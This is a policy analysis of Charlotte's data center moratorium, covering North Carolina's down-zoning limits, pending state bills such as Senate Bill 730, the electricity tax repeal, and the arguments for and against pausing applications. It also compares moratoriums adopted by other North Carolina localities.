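The law compares the new rules with what the land's "previous usage" allowed. A city could argue that that phrase means the owner's actual use, in which case the warehouse owner has lost nothing. But the provision also refers to uses "specified in a zoning ordinance," which favors the owner, and Charlotte's staff have not relied on the narrower reading.

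Staff told the council that the city can't remove data centers from these districts "as defined today," which leaves open whether a new definition would help. Charlotte could split its single category in two, allow only small data centers by right, and argue that "hyperscale data center" is a new use that no district ever allowed. A landowner would reply that the present definition has no size limit, so the change forbids something the code used to allow. The landowner seems to have the better argument, but Joyce and colleagues list newly created uses among the questions left unresolved by the law. The special permit requirement that the Southern Environmental Law Center's attorney requested in May would face a similar objection, because a use that needs a special permit is no longer allowed by right.

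The state's down-zoning law applies only to zoning. An amendment to a subdivision ordinance, for example, can't count as down-zoning, because cities adopt those ordinances under a different article of state law. Charlotte's noise ordinance is probably outside the law for a similar reason, which makes it one of the city's legally safer tools.

Legislators have tried to undo the restriction. In early 2025 they filed at least a dozen local bills, including Senate Bill 138 for Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte. Other bills would have restored the old authority statewide. Only the town of Mills River got an exemption, which let it adopt its own unified development ordinance. The restriction was still in place in February 2026, Charlotte staff listed it as current law in August, and it apparently remained in force in early December.

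### How staff sorted the options

On August 3, staff at the City of Charlotte sorted possible measures into four groups. The table condenses their lists.

| Subject | Already does | Can do | Cannot do | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | Studies the impact of large users; charges developers for upgrades; regulates wastewater and stormwater | Require a water conservation plan | Require specific cooling systems | Ongoing reports of water use |
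| Zoning | Sets rules for setbacks, height, landscaping, screening and trees; protects water supply watersheds; works with developers and residents on rezonings | Require community meetings or notices | Remove data centers, as now defined, from districts that allow them | A new definition, with added requirements for high-intensity sites |
| Energy | Offers a bonus for certified green buildings | Require an energy conservation plan | Require specific cooling systems | Measures in Senate Bill 730 |
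| Noise | Issues violations; has stricter limits near schools, houses of worship and medical facilities | Require a noise mitigation plan; update the noise ordinance | Eliminate noise completely | Wording of new limits, including for low-frequency hum |
| Light | Limits brightness; requires shielding against glare | Require a lighting study | Eliminate exterior lighting completely | Stricter limits on uplighting, spillover and color temperature |
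| Air | Relies on the county's air quality permit | Require an air quality impact assessment | Change air quality rules without state or federal authorization | Limiting fossil-fuel systems to emergencies and testing |

Staff also said the city could require a decommissioning plan, which would explain what happens to a site after the data center closes.

The limits on regulating noise and light in the "cannot do" column restrict the city little, since no data center could be silent or completely dark outside. The limits on regulating cooling systems and by-right districts matter much more, because equipment and location are two of the most direct ways to control a large data center, and the city largely cannot use them.

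Some measures under evaluation could also conflict with the down-zoning law. Stricter lighting rules would change the zoning text, which could make a business's existing lights nonconforming. The city might avoid this by applying the new limits only to new construction. The possible limit on fossil-fuel systems would keep a data center from running gas turbines for everyday power. Charlotte could call it a land-use rule, but an operator could argue that it is an air quality rule that the city has no authority to adopt.

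### Why a plan is easier to require than a cooling system

Staff said the city can't choose a data center's cooling system because North Carolina has a statewide building code. Charlotte's inspectors enforce the code, but the city can't simply add a ban on evaporative cooling to save water.

The application must include a water conservation plan that explains how the site will limit its water use. The developer still chooses the cooling system. The requirement does not change the land's permitted uses or density, so it should not count as down-zoning.

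Requiring a plan, however, may not change what the developer builds. If the rules set no limit on water use, the developer of a by-right project could submit a thorough plan to use a million gallons a day and still be entitled to a permit. The city could demand more from each plan, but a standard that only one kind of cooling system could meet would closely resemble a requirement to install that system.

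Noise plans should work better than water and energy plans because the city can set the noise limit itself. A developer would have to show before construction that the fans and generators will comply, and the city could measure the sound afterward. Water and energy plans would mainly give neighbors and utilities early information.

Staff said zoning staff would probably need outside reviewers to help judge all of these plans and studies. The city would also have to consider how to handle ongoing reports after a data center opens.

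The council has more influence when a developer needs a rezoning, because the developer can offer conditions to try to win votes, even if the city couldn't impose them on every data center. American Tower, for example, committed to closed-loop cooling in its plan for Hood Road.

### Senate Bill 730

The bill most likely to fill some of these gaps is Senate Bill 730. The state Senate passed it in May 2025 to count existing nuclear and large hydroelectric plants toward clean energy requirements, according to the UNC School of Government's *Expand CEPS/Nuclear and Hydro* (2025). A year later, House Republicans replaced its contents and named it the Ratepayer Protection Act. Alfini reported that it was one of five data center bills at the time and the first to move in committee.

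The data center rules in the North Carolina General Assembly's *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) apply only to data centers with a peak monthly demand of at least 100 MW. Hood Road and Digital Realty's Uptown building are far too small to be covered.

| Subject | What the bill would require |
|---|---|
| Site review | A study of sound at homes and schools within 500 feet; local governments could also require studies of water, air, heat, farmland, parks, historic sites and forests |
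| Water | A written commitment to closed-loop or liquid cooling, and state rules against evaporation as a primary cooling method |
| Electricity | A contract with minimum bills and protections for other customers if the data center defaults or leaves |
| Incentives | No local economic development incentives |

The bill would also stop governments from using eminent domain to acquire data center sites and would restrict ownership by parties from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

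Minimum bills would recover some of the utility's costs if a campus used less power than expected. Duke Energy would also have to report each data center's contracted and actual demand for the previous three years, which would help regulators spot inflated forecasts. The public might not see the contracts, because either party could designate them confidential, subject to review by the state utility commission.

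On June 2, the House dropped the 15-year minimum contract length described in news coverage. The replacement requires a term long enough to recover the utility's added costs, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 730* (2026). That term could be shorter or longer than 15 years.

Rep. Dean Arp, a Republican from Union County who helped write the new version, said local incentives are "not just a local" question because rates affect everyone in the state. WFAE's *NC bill proposes data center regulations* (2026) also reported Duke's estimate that data centers could account for up to 80% of the energy it needs to add for economic development projects. That estimate is probably the source of the 80% in NCEJN's flyer.

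The bill's limit on evaporative cooling would help Charlotte most, since the city can't impose one itself. But the water rules would exempt any data center that already had local approval for its site, apparently including PowerHouse and Moores Chapel. The contract rules could still apply to new electricity agreements for those campuses if they were signed after the bill became law.

The bill would not return any zoning power. It says only that the site review rules don't limit "existing local zoning authority," which the 2024 law has already narrowed. A noise study could show that a by-right campus would violate the noise ordinance, but it would not give the council a vote on the campus.

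#### Coal and nuclear power

The same bill would bar the state utility commission from letting Duke retire large coal or gas plants until Duke or another utility had a certificate to build a nuclear plant of at least 1,000 MW. WFAE's headline, *NC House advances bill addressing data center development, mandating new nuclear plant*, slightly overstates this, because the bill doesn't order Duke to build a nuclear plant.

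Duke plans to retire its North Carolina coal plants between 2031 and 2040. Rep. Brandon Lofton, a Democrat from Mecklenburg County, asked why the commission should have to wait for a nuclear project that could take years instead of looking for the cheapest option. Arp responded by asking Lofton to help him get nuclear power earlier.

The bill would also fund a study of how the state's 2050 carbon neutrality goal affects power bills. Critics feared the results could help legislators repeal the goal, as Skibell reported in *Stringent data center bill clears North Carolina state House* (2026).

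#### The House vote and the objections

The House approved the bill 69–44 on June 3, with two Democrats in favor. Several other Democrats liked the data center rules but opposed the bill because of its energy provisions, so the vote is a poor measure of support for regulating data centers. Rep. Pricey Harrison, a Democrat from Guilford County, had praised the data center rules in committee while raising climate concerns.

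The Data Center Coalition, an industry trade group, objected to the incentive ban, the cooling mandate and the required contract terms. Rep. Ray Jeffers, a Democrat from Person County, worried that the ban would keep his county from offering incentives for a planned Microsoft data center. Manufacturers feared the state might treat their factories as data centers if they added enough computing equipment. A June 3 amendment largely addressed this concern by excluding equipment that supports another main business, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 730 (2025-2026)* (2026).

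Some environmental advocates thought the rules were too weak. In Inside Climate News's *A New N.C. Ratepayer Bill Puts the Brakes on Data Centers*, a critic with a cabin near a 50 MW data center said the sound study should extend a mile instead of the bill's 500 feet, and the threshold should be 50 MW. The criticism of the distance is reasonable for low-frequency hum, which can travel much farther than 500 feet. CleanAIRE NC's *Senate Bill 730 Could Raise Costs for Customers and Weaken Oversight* called the data center rules "superficial concessions" and said the bill would lock customers into expensive fossil fuels.

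#### What has happened since June

The House version went back to the Senate, where it was in the Rules Committee in late June, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear powered-data center legislation advances in N.C. House* (2026). City staff still called the bill a proposal in August, and it apparently had not become law by early December. Some of its dates have passed, including a September 1 deadline for the state's water rules, so legislators would need to revise it.

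On July 23, Duke joined a voluntary federal pledge that households and small businesses would not pay for data centers' growing electricity costs. Governor Josh Stein and Attorney General Jeff Jackson asked for legally binding protections, as McLaughlin reported in *NC leaders push Duke Energy to make federal data center pledge legally binding* (2026). Senate Bill 730's contract rules are one way to provide them.

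### House Bill 1189 and the statewide moratorium

House Bill 1189, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Datacenter Transparency Act* (2026), would go much further for large projects. From August 1, 2026, to August 1, 2028, it would bar state agencies and local governments from issuing any permit or approval for siting a data center of 100 MW or more.

During that time, a research center at UNC-Chapel Hill would study how data centers affect the grid, electricity rates, water and wastewater, as well as air quality, noise and property values within three miles of them. Its report would be due by December 1, 2027. A separate part of the bill would require data centers to report their jobs, spending and local tax benefits each year to keep their sales tax exemptions.

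This is probably the two-year moratorium that Charlotte council members cited on October 26. The length matches, and its main sponsors come from both parties, which fits the members' description of bipartisan support. The match isn't certain, because others were also calling for a two-year halt. On October 13, four groups, including the Yadkin Riverkeeper, demanded one for hyperscale data centers, according to Moody's *Environmental, political advocates call for data center moratorium in NC* (2026).

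Sponsors filed House Bill 1189 on April 30, more than a month before Charlotte's first pause began. If members meant this bill, it wasn't a new development that could help justify the extension. The bill went to the House Rules Committee on May 5 and has apparently stayed there. Its proposed start date has passed without a statewide halt.

The bill would be narrower than Charlotte's pause because it would not cover a project the size of Hood Road, but broader because it has no explicit exemption for large projects that already have some approvals. If PowerHouse needed another permit that counted as an approval "for the siting" of a data center, the state halt might block it. PowerHouse would surely argue that its vested rights protect the project.

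### The tax exemption for electricity

Unlike the two bills, the repeal of the sales tax exemption on data centers' electricity became law when Stein signed the state budget, Senate Bill 257, on July 7, 2026. It applies from the first billing period that starts on or after August 6, according to the North Carolina Department of Revenue's *Important Notice* (2026).

Under the old law, a data center could buy electricity free of sales tax if it met wage and health insurance conditions and its owners or tenants invested at least $75 million within five years. A separate exemption covered certain internet companies' data centers with investments of at least $250 million. Both types now pay 7% sales tax on electricity but keep their exemptions for equipment, according to EY's *North Carolina repeals sales and use tax exemption for electricity* (2026).

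The equipment exemptions are worth more than the electricity exemption. State commerce officials estimated that the electricity exemption could cost about $160 million a year if developers built every potential project, WFAE (2026) reported, while exemptions for replacement equipment could cost another $205 million to $308 million a year. By those estimates, ending the electricity exemption removed roughly 35% to 45% of the potential yearly tax break. The budget also left in place a one-time exemption on construction materials, worth $1.5 billion to $2.3 billion. These estimates are all high because some of the projects will never be built.

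Stein had wanted to phase out the other exemptions too. The Data Center Coalition responded that ending all of them would signal that the state was "closed for business," as Skibell reported in *Data centers push back on North Carolina's tax plan* (2026). The partial repeal will be only a weak test of that warning because the larger tax breaks remain.

Charlotte won't share in the new tax revenue from these data centers. North Carolina normally distributes 44% of its electricity sales tax to cities, but the General Assembly excluded their electricity tax in a companion law, so the state keeps the cities' share. A campus that spent $100 million a year on electricity would owe $7 million in tax, of which about $3.1 million would go into the pool for cities under the usual formula.

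### The November elections and the 2027 session

Voters chose all 170 members of the General Assembly in November 2026, but the winners don't take office until January, so the elections had no immediate effect on the down-zoning law or the pending bills. Both bills belong to the 2025–26 session, and sponsors will have to file new versions if legislators don't pass them before it ends.

Charlotte's pause can last until October 2027, which gives the city time to lobby the new legislature. Staff have suggested making data center regulation a priority in the city's requests to the state. A new version of Senate Bill 730 could limit water use and protect electricity customers, but unless the down-zoning law also changes, the council would still need owners' consent to take data centers off the by-right list.

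That may be hard to get. The last legislature let the Mecklenburg bill die, and when Stein signed the budget he called some of its provisions "hostile to local governments, especially Charlotte" (North Carolina Governor's Office, *Governor Stein Signs State Budget, Enacting Historic Pay Raises for Teachers*, 2026). An exemption only for data centers might have a better chance than a full repeal, since legislators from both parties have supported treating the largest ones differently from other development.

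## The case for the pause and the objections to it

The fullest statement of the case for the pause came from council member Dimple Ajmera, in *Why Charlotte Pressed Pause on Data Centers*. Together with statements by council member Victoria Watlington and the advocacy group Sustain Charlotte, it amounts to an argument with five premises:

1. New data centers are far larger than the ones the city had in mind when it wrote its code.
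2. The city's current rules don't manage the effects of such large sites.
3. Without a pause, developers would win approvals before better rules were ready.
4. A short pause costs little.
5. The city can use the time to adopt rules that make a real difference.

If all five premises are true, the city should stop taking applications until it has the new rules. Opponents object to each premise, although many accept that Charlotte needs new rules. Rob Nanfelt of the Real Estate and Building Industry Coalition told Fahey that a task force "makes all kinds of sense." His worry about a moratorium was "the intentions of whatever the next step is."

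### Are the new data centers really different?

The average American data center drew about 40 MW in 2025, according to an industry forecast quoted in *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a policy brief from the Rockefeller Institute of Government in New York. The PowerHouse campus would draw at least seven times as much. That campus and Digital Realty's Moores Chapel campus would each be larger than any data center now in North Carolina, according to *Charlotte residents demand moratorium on data centers during public hearing*.

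The claim that nobody could have foreseen very large data centers is harder to support. Google built the first hyperscale data center in Oregon in 2006, 17 years before Charlotte's current code took effect. The council approved PowerHouse less than four months after the code took effect. The city knew about very large data centers, but its code still put them in the same category as small ones.

NAIOP Charlotte objects that the pause treats small and large data centers alike. It argues that a policy that applies the same rules to a 30,000-square-foot edge site and a gigawatt-scale AI campus will either restrict the small one too much or regulate the large one too little. Sustain Charlotte took a similar view before the June vote, when it wanted the moratorium to cover stand-alone data centers, "particularly large-scale commercial and hyperscale" ones.

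The two groups therefore agree on much of the policy and disagree mainly about whether to stop applications while the city writes it. In June the city could reasonably say it needed time to decide where to set the cutoff between small and large data centers. That reason is weaker now, because NAIOP Charlotte has published size bands and state legislators have drafted rules for data centers of 100 MW or more.

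### Do the current rules fall short?

Ajmera wrote that the question was whether Charlotte has "the right policy framework" for data centers, not whether they are good or bad. Critics can point out that the city already has a noise ordinance, studies the water needs of large users and charges developers for upgrades. The council could also negotiate conditions for both hyperscale campuses, because both needed rezoning.

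Some of the supporters' complaints were about problems other than weak zoning standards. In WSOC-TV's *City leaders call for data center moratorium* (2026), Antoinette Mingo said that construction of PowerHouse began before she could ask many questions. That is better evidence of poor notice than of weak standards, and the city could require better notice without a pause. Speakers at the May hearing also brought up Fayetteville, Georgia, where a data center took 30 million gallons of water and paid nothing for it, according to public radio coverage. Zoning standards would not have prevented that, because it was a failure of metering or billing.

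The premise is much stronger for by-right projects, where the council can't negotiate and only the written standards protect neighbors. Staff's list of possible additions, including plans for closing a site and limits on low-frequency hum, suggests that those standards have gaps.

### Could the city have written the rules without a pause?

In July the city council in Columbus, Ohio, chose to pursue data center regulations even though residents wanted a ban, according to WYSU's *Columbus City Council to pursue data center regulations instead of ban* (2026). One proposed law would require plans for decommissioning a data center, and two others cover water use and sewer connections. Operators would have to estimate their water use and assess whether they could use treated wastewater.

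Salisbury, northeast of Charlotte, amended its development ordinance on June 2, six days before Charlotte's vote. The amendment lets developers apply to build data centers but limits the centers' size, noise and water use, Carolina Public Press reported. The developer of a proposed data center had asked for the change.

Salisbury's example helps opponents less than it first seems. The town apparently allowed data centers and set limits on them at the same time, so developers had nothing to gain by applying early. Charlotte already allowed data centers by right in several districts, and the state's permit choice rule would have let developers avoid stricter rules by applying before they took effect.

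Whether developers would have rushed to file is uncertain. The only by-right project on the city's June list was a 12 MW building, and a campus like PowerHouse needs more than 100 acres. A count of the large parcels left in Charlotte's by-right districts would help settle the question. There was demand in the wider region. NAIOP Charlotte reports that Duke Energy received more than 300 leads in 2025 and that 48 projects advanced.

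Opponents can also argue that the pause came too late, because it exempts the largest known projects. Sustain Charlotte, however, argued that the exemptions made a pause "even more urgent," since more projects could advance before the city had clear policies. Watlington defended the exemptions as fair to companies that had spent money relying on the city's approval.

Sustain Charlotte's reply is only partly convincing. The exempt campuses show that large projects can be approved before good rules are in place, but the council voted for both, so they aren't evidence that developers were using by-right zoning to avoid it. The better reason to act early is that an unnecessary pause eventually ends, while a campus approved under weak rules may operate for decades.

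### What a pause costs

Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition told Carolina Public Press that local moratoriums signal that an area is "closed for business" to data centers and other large projects. Bobbi Jo Lazarus, who spoke for real estate developers at the May hearing, warned against "stepping backward on the infrastructure that supports modern business," according to WCCB Charlotte's *Charlotte Residents weigh in on proposed data center moratorium*. She also said the city shouldn't ignore residents' concerns.

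This kind of signal is hard to measure. NAIOP Charlotte says organized opposition delayed or canceled more than $64 billion in projects nationally between May 2024 and March 2025. That total combines delays with cancellations, which have very different costs, and it measures the effect of opposition in general, not of moratoriums.

Investors also face skepticism in competing states. The North Carolina Office of the Governor (2026) reported in April that Georgia's Senate had passed a bill to end the sales tax exemption for new data centers, and that Virginia's proposed Senate budget would start phasing out its exemptions in 2027 instead of 2035. A tax increase is less of an obstacle than a refusal to take applications, but Charlotte is not the only place becoming less welcoming to data centers.

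The unions complained in October about lost construction work, a more concrete harm. Jason Brown, a representative of the Michigan union UA Local 333, objected more broadly to Lansing's six-month moratorium. He said it could hurt the economy and felt like being "unwilling to hear any new ideas," according to Michigan Public's *Lansing passes 6-month data center moratorium* (2026).

In Charlotte, any gap in work is more likely to appear after the pause than during it, as the exempt projects finish and fewer new ones are ready to start.

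A delay of a few months would probably do developers little harm, judging by the industry's own timelines. A new substation takes two to three years, according to NAIOP Charlotte, and generators take more than 42 weeks to arrive. A developer could work on the power connection during the pause and apply to the city afterward, but many would hesitate to commit the money without knowing what the city will allow. Duke charges a nonrefundable $100,000 for a study and may require a developer to post much more for a substation.

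### The $1.3 billion in taxes

Diorio also said data centers delivered more than $1.3 billion in state and local taxes to North Carolina in 2024. The number appears to come from *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), a study that the coalition commissioned from PwC, an accounting and consulting firm. PwC estimated $1.391 billion, with $879 million going to the state and $512 million to local governments.

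Much of that money came from outside the data center industry. PwC used a standard economic model to add up the industry's own activity, its suppliers' activity, and the spending of people who work for either. The industry itself produced about 35% of the economic value in PwC's North Carolina total. If taxes were split the same way, its own share would be about $490 million.

Even that would be an estimate, not a count of tax payments. The state's share of the taxes is about 63% in both 2023 and 2024, whether or not PwC includes the effects of data centers in other states. This constant share suggests that PwC applied statewide averages. Data centers probably pay a different mix, because North Carolina exempts their equipment from sales tax while local governments can tax their property.

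PwC also defines the industry broadly, counting data center services "wherever they are produced," including in companies that government statistics place in other industries. It found just over 1 million direct jobs nationwide in 2023, about twice the 500,000 that Scott cites from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Two other organizations have studied Virginia's industry in detail, which allows a further check.

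| Virginia data centers | PwC, 2023 | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jobs | 47,870 | 17,900 in operations (Northern Virginia Technology Council, 2023) |
| All jobs supported | 174,480 | 78,140 (Northern Virginia Technology Council, 2023); 74,000 (state audit commission, 2024 report) |
| Contribution to the economy | $28.8 billion | $9.1 billion (state audit commission, 2024 report) |

The technology council's numbers come from Scott, and the audit commission's come from *How do data centers benefit the state's economy?*, a pro-data-center handout on the Minnesota House of Representatives' website. PwC's totals include effects in Virginia from data centers in other states, which explains part of the difference. But PwC's figure for direct economic value alone, $13.2 billion, is higher than the audit commission's total.

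The overcount may be larger in North Carolina. PwC gives the state about half as many direct jobs as Virginia, even though Virginia has six times as many data centers by Scott's count. Many of the 25,750 direct jobs PwC reports for North Carolina in 2024 must be outside data centers, because they would average roughly 250 for each of the state's 100 or so data centers, including some that are little more than a large room.

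The $1.3 billion figure is a poor measure of what the pause costs, even if the industry's taxes are not trivial. PwC says its results show activity that the industry supports, not activity that it newly creates. The pause also does not apply to existing data centers, so they will keep paying whatever they pay now. The NC Chamber's *Data Centers and North Carolina's Competitive Future* refers readers to the same PwC study, so it is not a second source for the numbers.

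The state's tax breaks for data centers also cost state and local governments up to $57 million a year, according to state figures that Inside Climate News (2026) reported before the legislature ended the electricity exemption. A 2015 legislative estimate put the annual value of an exemption at $4 million. The North Carolina Office of the Governor says data centers don't have to report how much they claim, so any net figure is uncertain.

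### Investment and property taxes

NAIOP Charlotte says the 48 projects that advanced through Duke Energy in 2025 account for $24 billion in investment and 40,000 jobs. The figures come from a Duke briefing. NAIOP Charlotte calls the projects "NC projects" and does not say that all of them are data centers.

Many of the 48 projects appear not to be data centers. Dividing the $24 billion of investment by the 40,000 jobs gives $600,000 per job. By NAIOP Charlotte's own figures, Apple's data center in Maiden, northwest of Charlotte, represents more than $6 billion and about 400 permanent jobs, or about $15 million per job. Either the 48 projects include factories and other employers, or the 40,000 jobs include a great deal of temporary work. Some of the $24 billion, which is planned investment, may also never arrive.

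Property tax is a better argument for data centers, particularly for a city. NAIOP Charlotte says a data center's tax assessment is ten times that of an e-commerce warehouse on the same parcel, and a data center adds few children to schools and few cars to roads. Maiden cut its tax rate from 40 to 38 cents per $100 of property value over 15 years while paying for a fire station, a police headquarters and a town hall. The lower rate saves the owner of a $300,000 home $60 a year, although the new buildings may matter more to residents.

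One campus would affect Charlotte's tax rate far less than Maiden's because Charlotte is much larger. Loudoun County, Virginia, gets about a third of its property tax revenue from data centers, but its region has the world's largest concentration of them. Scott cautions that Virginia's experience may not apply to more typical places.

Some supporters of the pause accept the revenue argument and want residents to get a share of the money. Craig Reynolds, a resident who backed the moratorium at the May hearing, asked the city to return data center tax revenue to residents to offset their electricity and water bills, WCCB Charlotte reported.

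### Permanent and construction jobs

Ajmera said in April that data centers bring three to five jobs. That may be right for a small edge site but is much too low for a large campus. Google's first hyperscale site employs 200 data center operators, and about 400 people work at Apple's Maiden campus.

Scott reviewed studies from 2019 to 2024 and found that data center projects supported between 12 and 30 temporary construction jobs for every permanent one. A typical project in Virginia employs about 1,500 construction workers. At those ratios, it would support 50 to 125 permanent jobs.

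Across Virginia, the technology council counted only about two construction jobs for each operations job. The ratio is lower because permanent jobs accumulate as more data centers open, while construction jobs end with each project. Construction can still provide steady work where developers keep building. Data centers account for 22% of construction jobs in Northern Virginia, and Charlotte's unions could reasonably hope for something similar on a smaller scale. NAIOP Charlotte says the construction jobs pay about 60% more than the local median wage.

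### Can the city adopt rules that matter?

Before the June vote, Ajmera promised "meaningful guardrails," according to WFAE's *Charlotte City Council will hold a vote* (2026). According to the City of Charlotte's summary, speakers against the moratorium replied that state law doesn't let the city change where it already allows data centers by right. More time to write rules is less useful if the city can't adopt the most effective ones.

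This is the weakest of the five premises. The city has little control over where data centers are built or how they are cooled, so it can mainly set noise limits and require plans. Those rules would help people who live beside cooling fans but would do little for residents who want fewer hyperscale campuses in Charlotte.

Nanfelt's worry, by contrast, is about what the city does after the pause, and the less power the city has, the less reason his members have to fear that. Both objections could still have some force if the city adopted rules that cost developers money but did little for neighbors, such as requiring long reports that nobody acts on.

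### From 150 days to 497

In June, Ajmera argued that "a 150-day pause today can prevent years of unintended consequences tomorrow." The pause can now last 497 days, more than three times as long, although city planners had expected to need only three to six months.

The cost of a pause depends on whether developers wait or build elsewhere. A $1 billion campus taxed at Maiden's rate would bring in $3.8 million a year in property tax. A delay of 150 days would cost the local government about $1.6 million in revenue, and a delay of 497 days about $5.2 million. If the developer built in another state instead, the government would lose $3.8 million a year at first, and less as the equipment aged. A longer pause makes developers more likely to leave, because land options expire and some developers apply for power in several states at once.

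The extra time is also less useful if the city spends it waiting for the legislature, which may do nothing before October 2027. Ajmera gave a better reason for the extension in September, when she told Alfini that the city should set "clear rules for our residents and our businesses to follow." Clear rules would also benefit developers, and waiting longer for a complete set could be better for them than getting a few hurried rules sooner.

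In June, it was reasonable to claim that the pause would do little harm to most developers. The extension makes that doubtful, particularly for small projects, which face the same delay as hyperscale campuses even though they were never the main reason for the pause. The council could reduce the harm without giving up much by exempting data centers of up to 5 MW, the upper limit of NAIOP Charlotte's range for edge data centers. American Tower's 3 MW project on Hood Road could then have its rezoning hearing, and the council could still reject it.

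## Other data center moratoriums in North Carolina

More than 30 local governments in North Carolina halted new data centers between February and late August 2026, according to Carolina Journal, a Raleigh news outlet. This is the best available count, but the total has probably grown since, because Raleigh's moratorium seems to date from October. The state has 100 counties and more than 500 cities and towns, so most local governments have not adopted a moratorium.

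The table begins with the 12 communities that Charlotte city staff listed on June 1, then adds later ones. Most of the end dates for the Raleigh and Durham area come from WFAE's *Durham County joins a growing list of areas that have paused data* (2026). Most of the others are the starting month plus the length of the moratorium.

| Community | Adopted | Length | Stated end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates County | June 2025, or early 2026 | 1 year | June 2026, or early 2027 |
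| Chatham County | February 11, 2026 | 1 year | February 2027 |
| Canton | February 2026 | 1 year | February 2027 |
| Kings Mountain | February 2026 | 6 months | August 2026 |
| Boone | March 2026 | 1 year | March 2027 |
| Brevard | March 2026 | 90 days | June 2026 |
| Apex | April 2026 | 1 year | April 2027 |
| Orange County | April 2026 | 1 year | April 2027 |
| Rowan County | April 2026 | 1 year | April 2027 |
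| Swain County | April 2026 | 1 year | April 2027 |
| Wendell | April 2026 | About 8 months | December 31, 2026 |
| Durham (city) | May 2026 | 60 days, then longer | May 2027 |
| Clyde | By late May 2026 | 1 year | About May 2027 |
| Harnett County | May 2026 | 1 year | May 2027 |
| Hillsborough | By early June 2026 | 2 months | By early August 2026 |
| Boiling Spring Lakes | June 8, 2026 | 1 year | June 2027 |
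| Davie County | July 2026 | 1 year | July 2027 |
| Yadkin County | August 2026 | 2 years | August 2028 |
| Durham County | August 24, 2026 | 9 months | May 2027 |
| Cary | Late August 2026 | 18 months | February 2028 |
| Raleigh | About October 2026 | 6 months | April 6, 2027 |

Gates County's moratorium has two possible dates. Charlotte's staff gave June 2025, but Axios (2026) reported in February that Gates County, Chatham County and Canton had acted "in recent weeks." Based on their stated terms, at least 17 of the 21 moratoriums should still have been running in early December. The table omits at least ten of the communities that Carolina Journal counted.

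Some of the newer moratoriums are much longer than the 12 on the June list, none of which had an original term of more than a year. Davie County's commissioners unanimously chose one year in July (Laissle, 2026, *Davie County passes one-year data center moratorium*), but neighboring Yadkin County chose two years in August. In October, Guilford County delayed a vote on a six-month moratorium after residents argued that it was too short (Laissle, 2026, *Guilford County delays data center moratorium*).

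Charlotte's pause of up to 16 months is longer than any other in the table except Cary's and Yadkin County's. All of these moratoriums depend on the same state law, which ties a moratorium's length to the work it is meant to allow time for. If someone sued, Yadkin County would have to explain why it needed twice as long as the neighboring county.

### Rowan County acted after a project had begun

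In November 2025, Edged Energy, a data center company, bought land for a 400-acre project in Rowan County, northeast of Charlotte, and then began work. Residents started a petition and a website and filled local meetings. Mark Ortiz, who helped organize them, told Carolina Public Press that the people closest to the site worried most about noise, heat and water. In April the county commissioners adopted a one-year moratorium, but it doesn't apply to the Edged project. University City residents are in a similar position with the PowerHouse campus.

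Rowan County's moratorium also does not stop projects in Salisbury, the county seat, which makes its own zoning decisions. Salisbury passed rules for a different data center in June, while the county's moratorium was in force. Chatham County's moratorium likewise covers only unincorporated areas, according to the Chatham County (2026) announcement.

Laissle (2026) reported in *Yadkinville data center projects not affected by county moratorium* that two projects in the town of Yadkinville are going ahead despite Yadkin County's two-year moratorium. The same division of authority probably explains why. A developer turned away by a county can look for land inside a town or ask a town to annex the site.

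### Hillsborough acted before anyone applied

Hillsborough, a town of just under 10,000 people in Orange County, had received no requests for data centers when it adopted a two-month moratorium. Nobody spoke at the public hearing. Mayor Mark Bell told Carolina Public Press that the town had little spare water and sewer capacity and "could not support a hyperscale data center." The town wanted time to consider new planning rules that would define data centers.

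Boiling Spring Lakes, a coastal town in Brunswick County, adopted a one-year moratorium on June 8, the same night as Charlotte. The town had no data center proposals either, and growth in the county was already straining water and sewer systems. Town Manager Gordon Hargrove said the town was not against data centers but wanted to be able to say "if and how we want them."

A town with no data center applications still has a reason to adopt a moratorium, because permit choice would let a developer who applied before the rules changed keep the old ones. Acting early also carries less legal risk, since no developer has a permit or has spent millions of dollars relying on one.

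In Apex, southwest of Raleigh, Mayor Pro Tem Terry Mahaffey proposed a one-year moratorium just after the town's main applicant, Natelli, withdrew its 300 MW data center project, INDY Week reported. Natelli said it would decide what to do if Apex later changed its code to allow data centers. Apex is using the moratorium to update that code, so the project could return under the new rules.

In the mountains, the concern began with cryptocurrency mining, which, like a data center, fills buildings with computers and cooling fans. Haywood County's commissioners began considering rules for it in early 2023, after mining operations in other western counties had produced persistent noise. Smoky Mountain News reported that Clyde became the fourth local government in Haywood County to take a position on the issue when it adopted its moratorium.

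### Durham started with 60 days

Durham's city council first adopted a 60-day moratorium, the longest that state law allows with only one week's newspaper notice. The city later extended it to May 2027. The short moratorium let Durham stop applications quickly and do the slower work afterward, but the city had to go through the approval process twice.

Durham County followed on August 24 with a nine-month moratorium that also ends in May. The city and county share planning staff, who are working with Central Pines Regional Council and other communities on a model ordinance for the whole region. *Durham Board of County Commissioners Approve Data Center Moratorium* (Jones, 2026) reports that staff expected to have a draft by December, start the adoption process in January and finish by May.

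Durham's schedule leaves about five months between a finished draft and a final vote. Charlotte originally allowed 75 days for drafting, the hearing and the vote combined. If Durham's estimate is realistic, Charlotte was likely to need an extension from the start.

#### Exempting smaller data centers

Durham County has an estimated 15 to 20 data centers. Most either serve a single company or are edge sites. The commissioners considered stopping all new ones but didn't want to hold back companies in and around Research Triangle Park, a large business campus. They exempted data centers smaller than 100,000 square feet.

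WFAE reported that the exemption also requires closed-loop cooling and prohibits diesel backup generators. Jones's summary includes only the size limit. If all three conditions apply, the exemption would be narrow, because most data centers rely on diesel for backup. Even American Tower's 40,000-square-foot project in Charlotte might not qualify.

The vote was 4–1, and the one opponent, Nida Allam, wanted a stricter moratorium with no exemption. The Haw River Assembly, an environmental group, also objected to the exemption, arguing in *Durham County Passes Data Center Moratorium, Keeps the 100,000 Square Foot Exemption* that floor area is a poor guide to how much water a data center needs, because water use depends on power.

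The projects on Charlotte's list support that argument. At the power density of the Hood Road and Uptown projects, a 100,000-square-foot building would draw about 7 MW. At PowerHouse's density, it would draw 24 to 40 MW, about as much as Meta's whole site in Forest City.

A limit in megawatts would therefore match the effects better, but it would be harder to enforce than a limit on building size, which an inspector can measure. Commissioner Larissa Williamson pointed out that the county has no enforcement powers over electricity use and might be unable to check whether an operator was using only the amount it had certified. Charlotte will face the same choice if it decides to treat small data centers differently.

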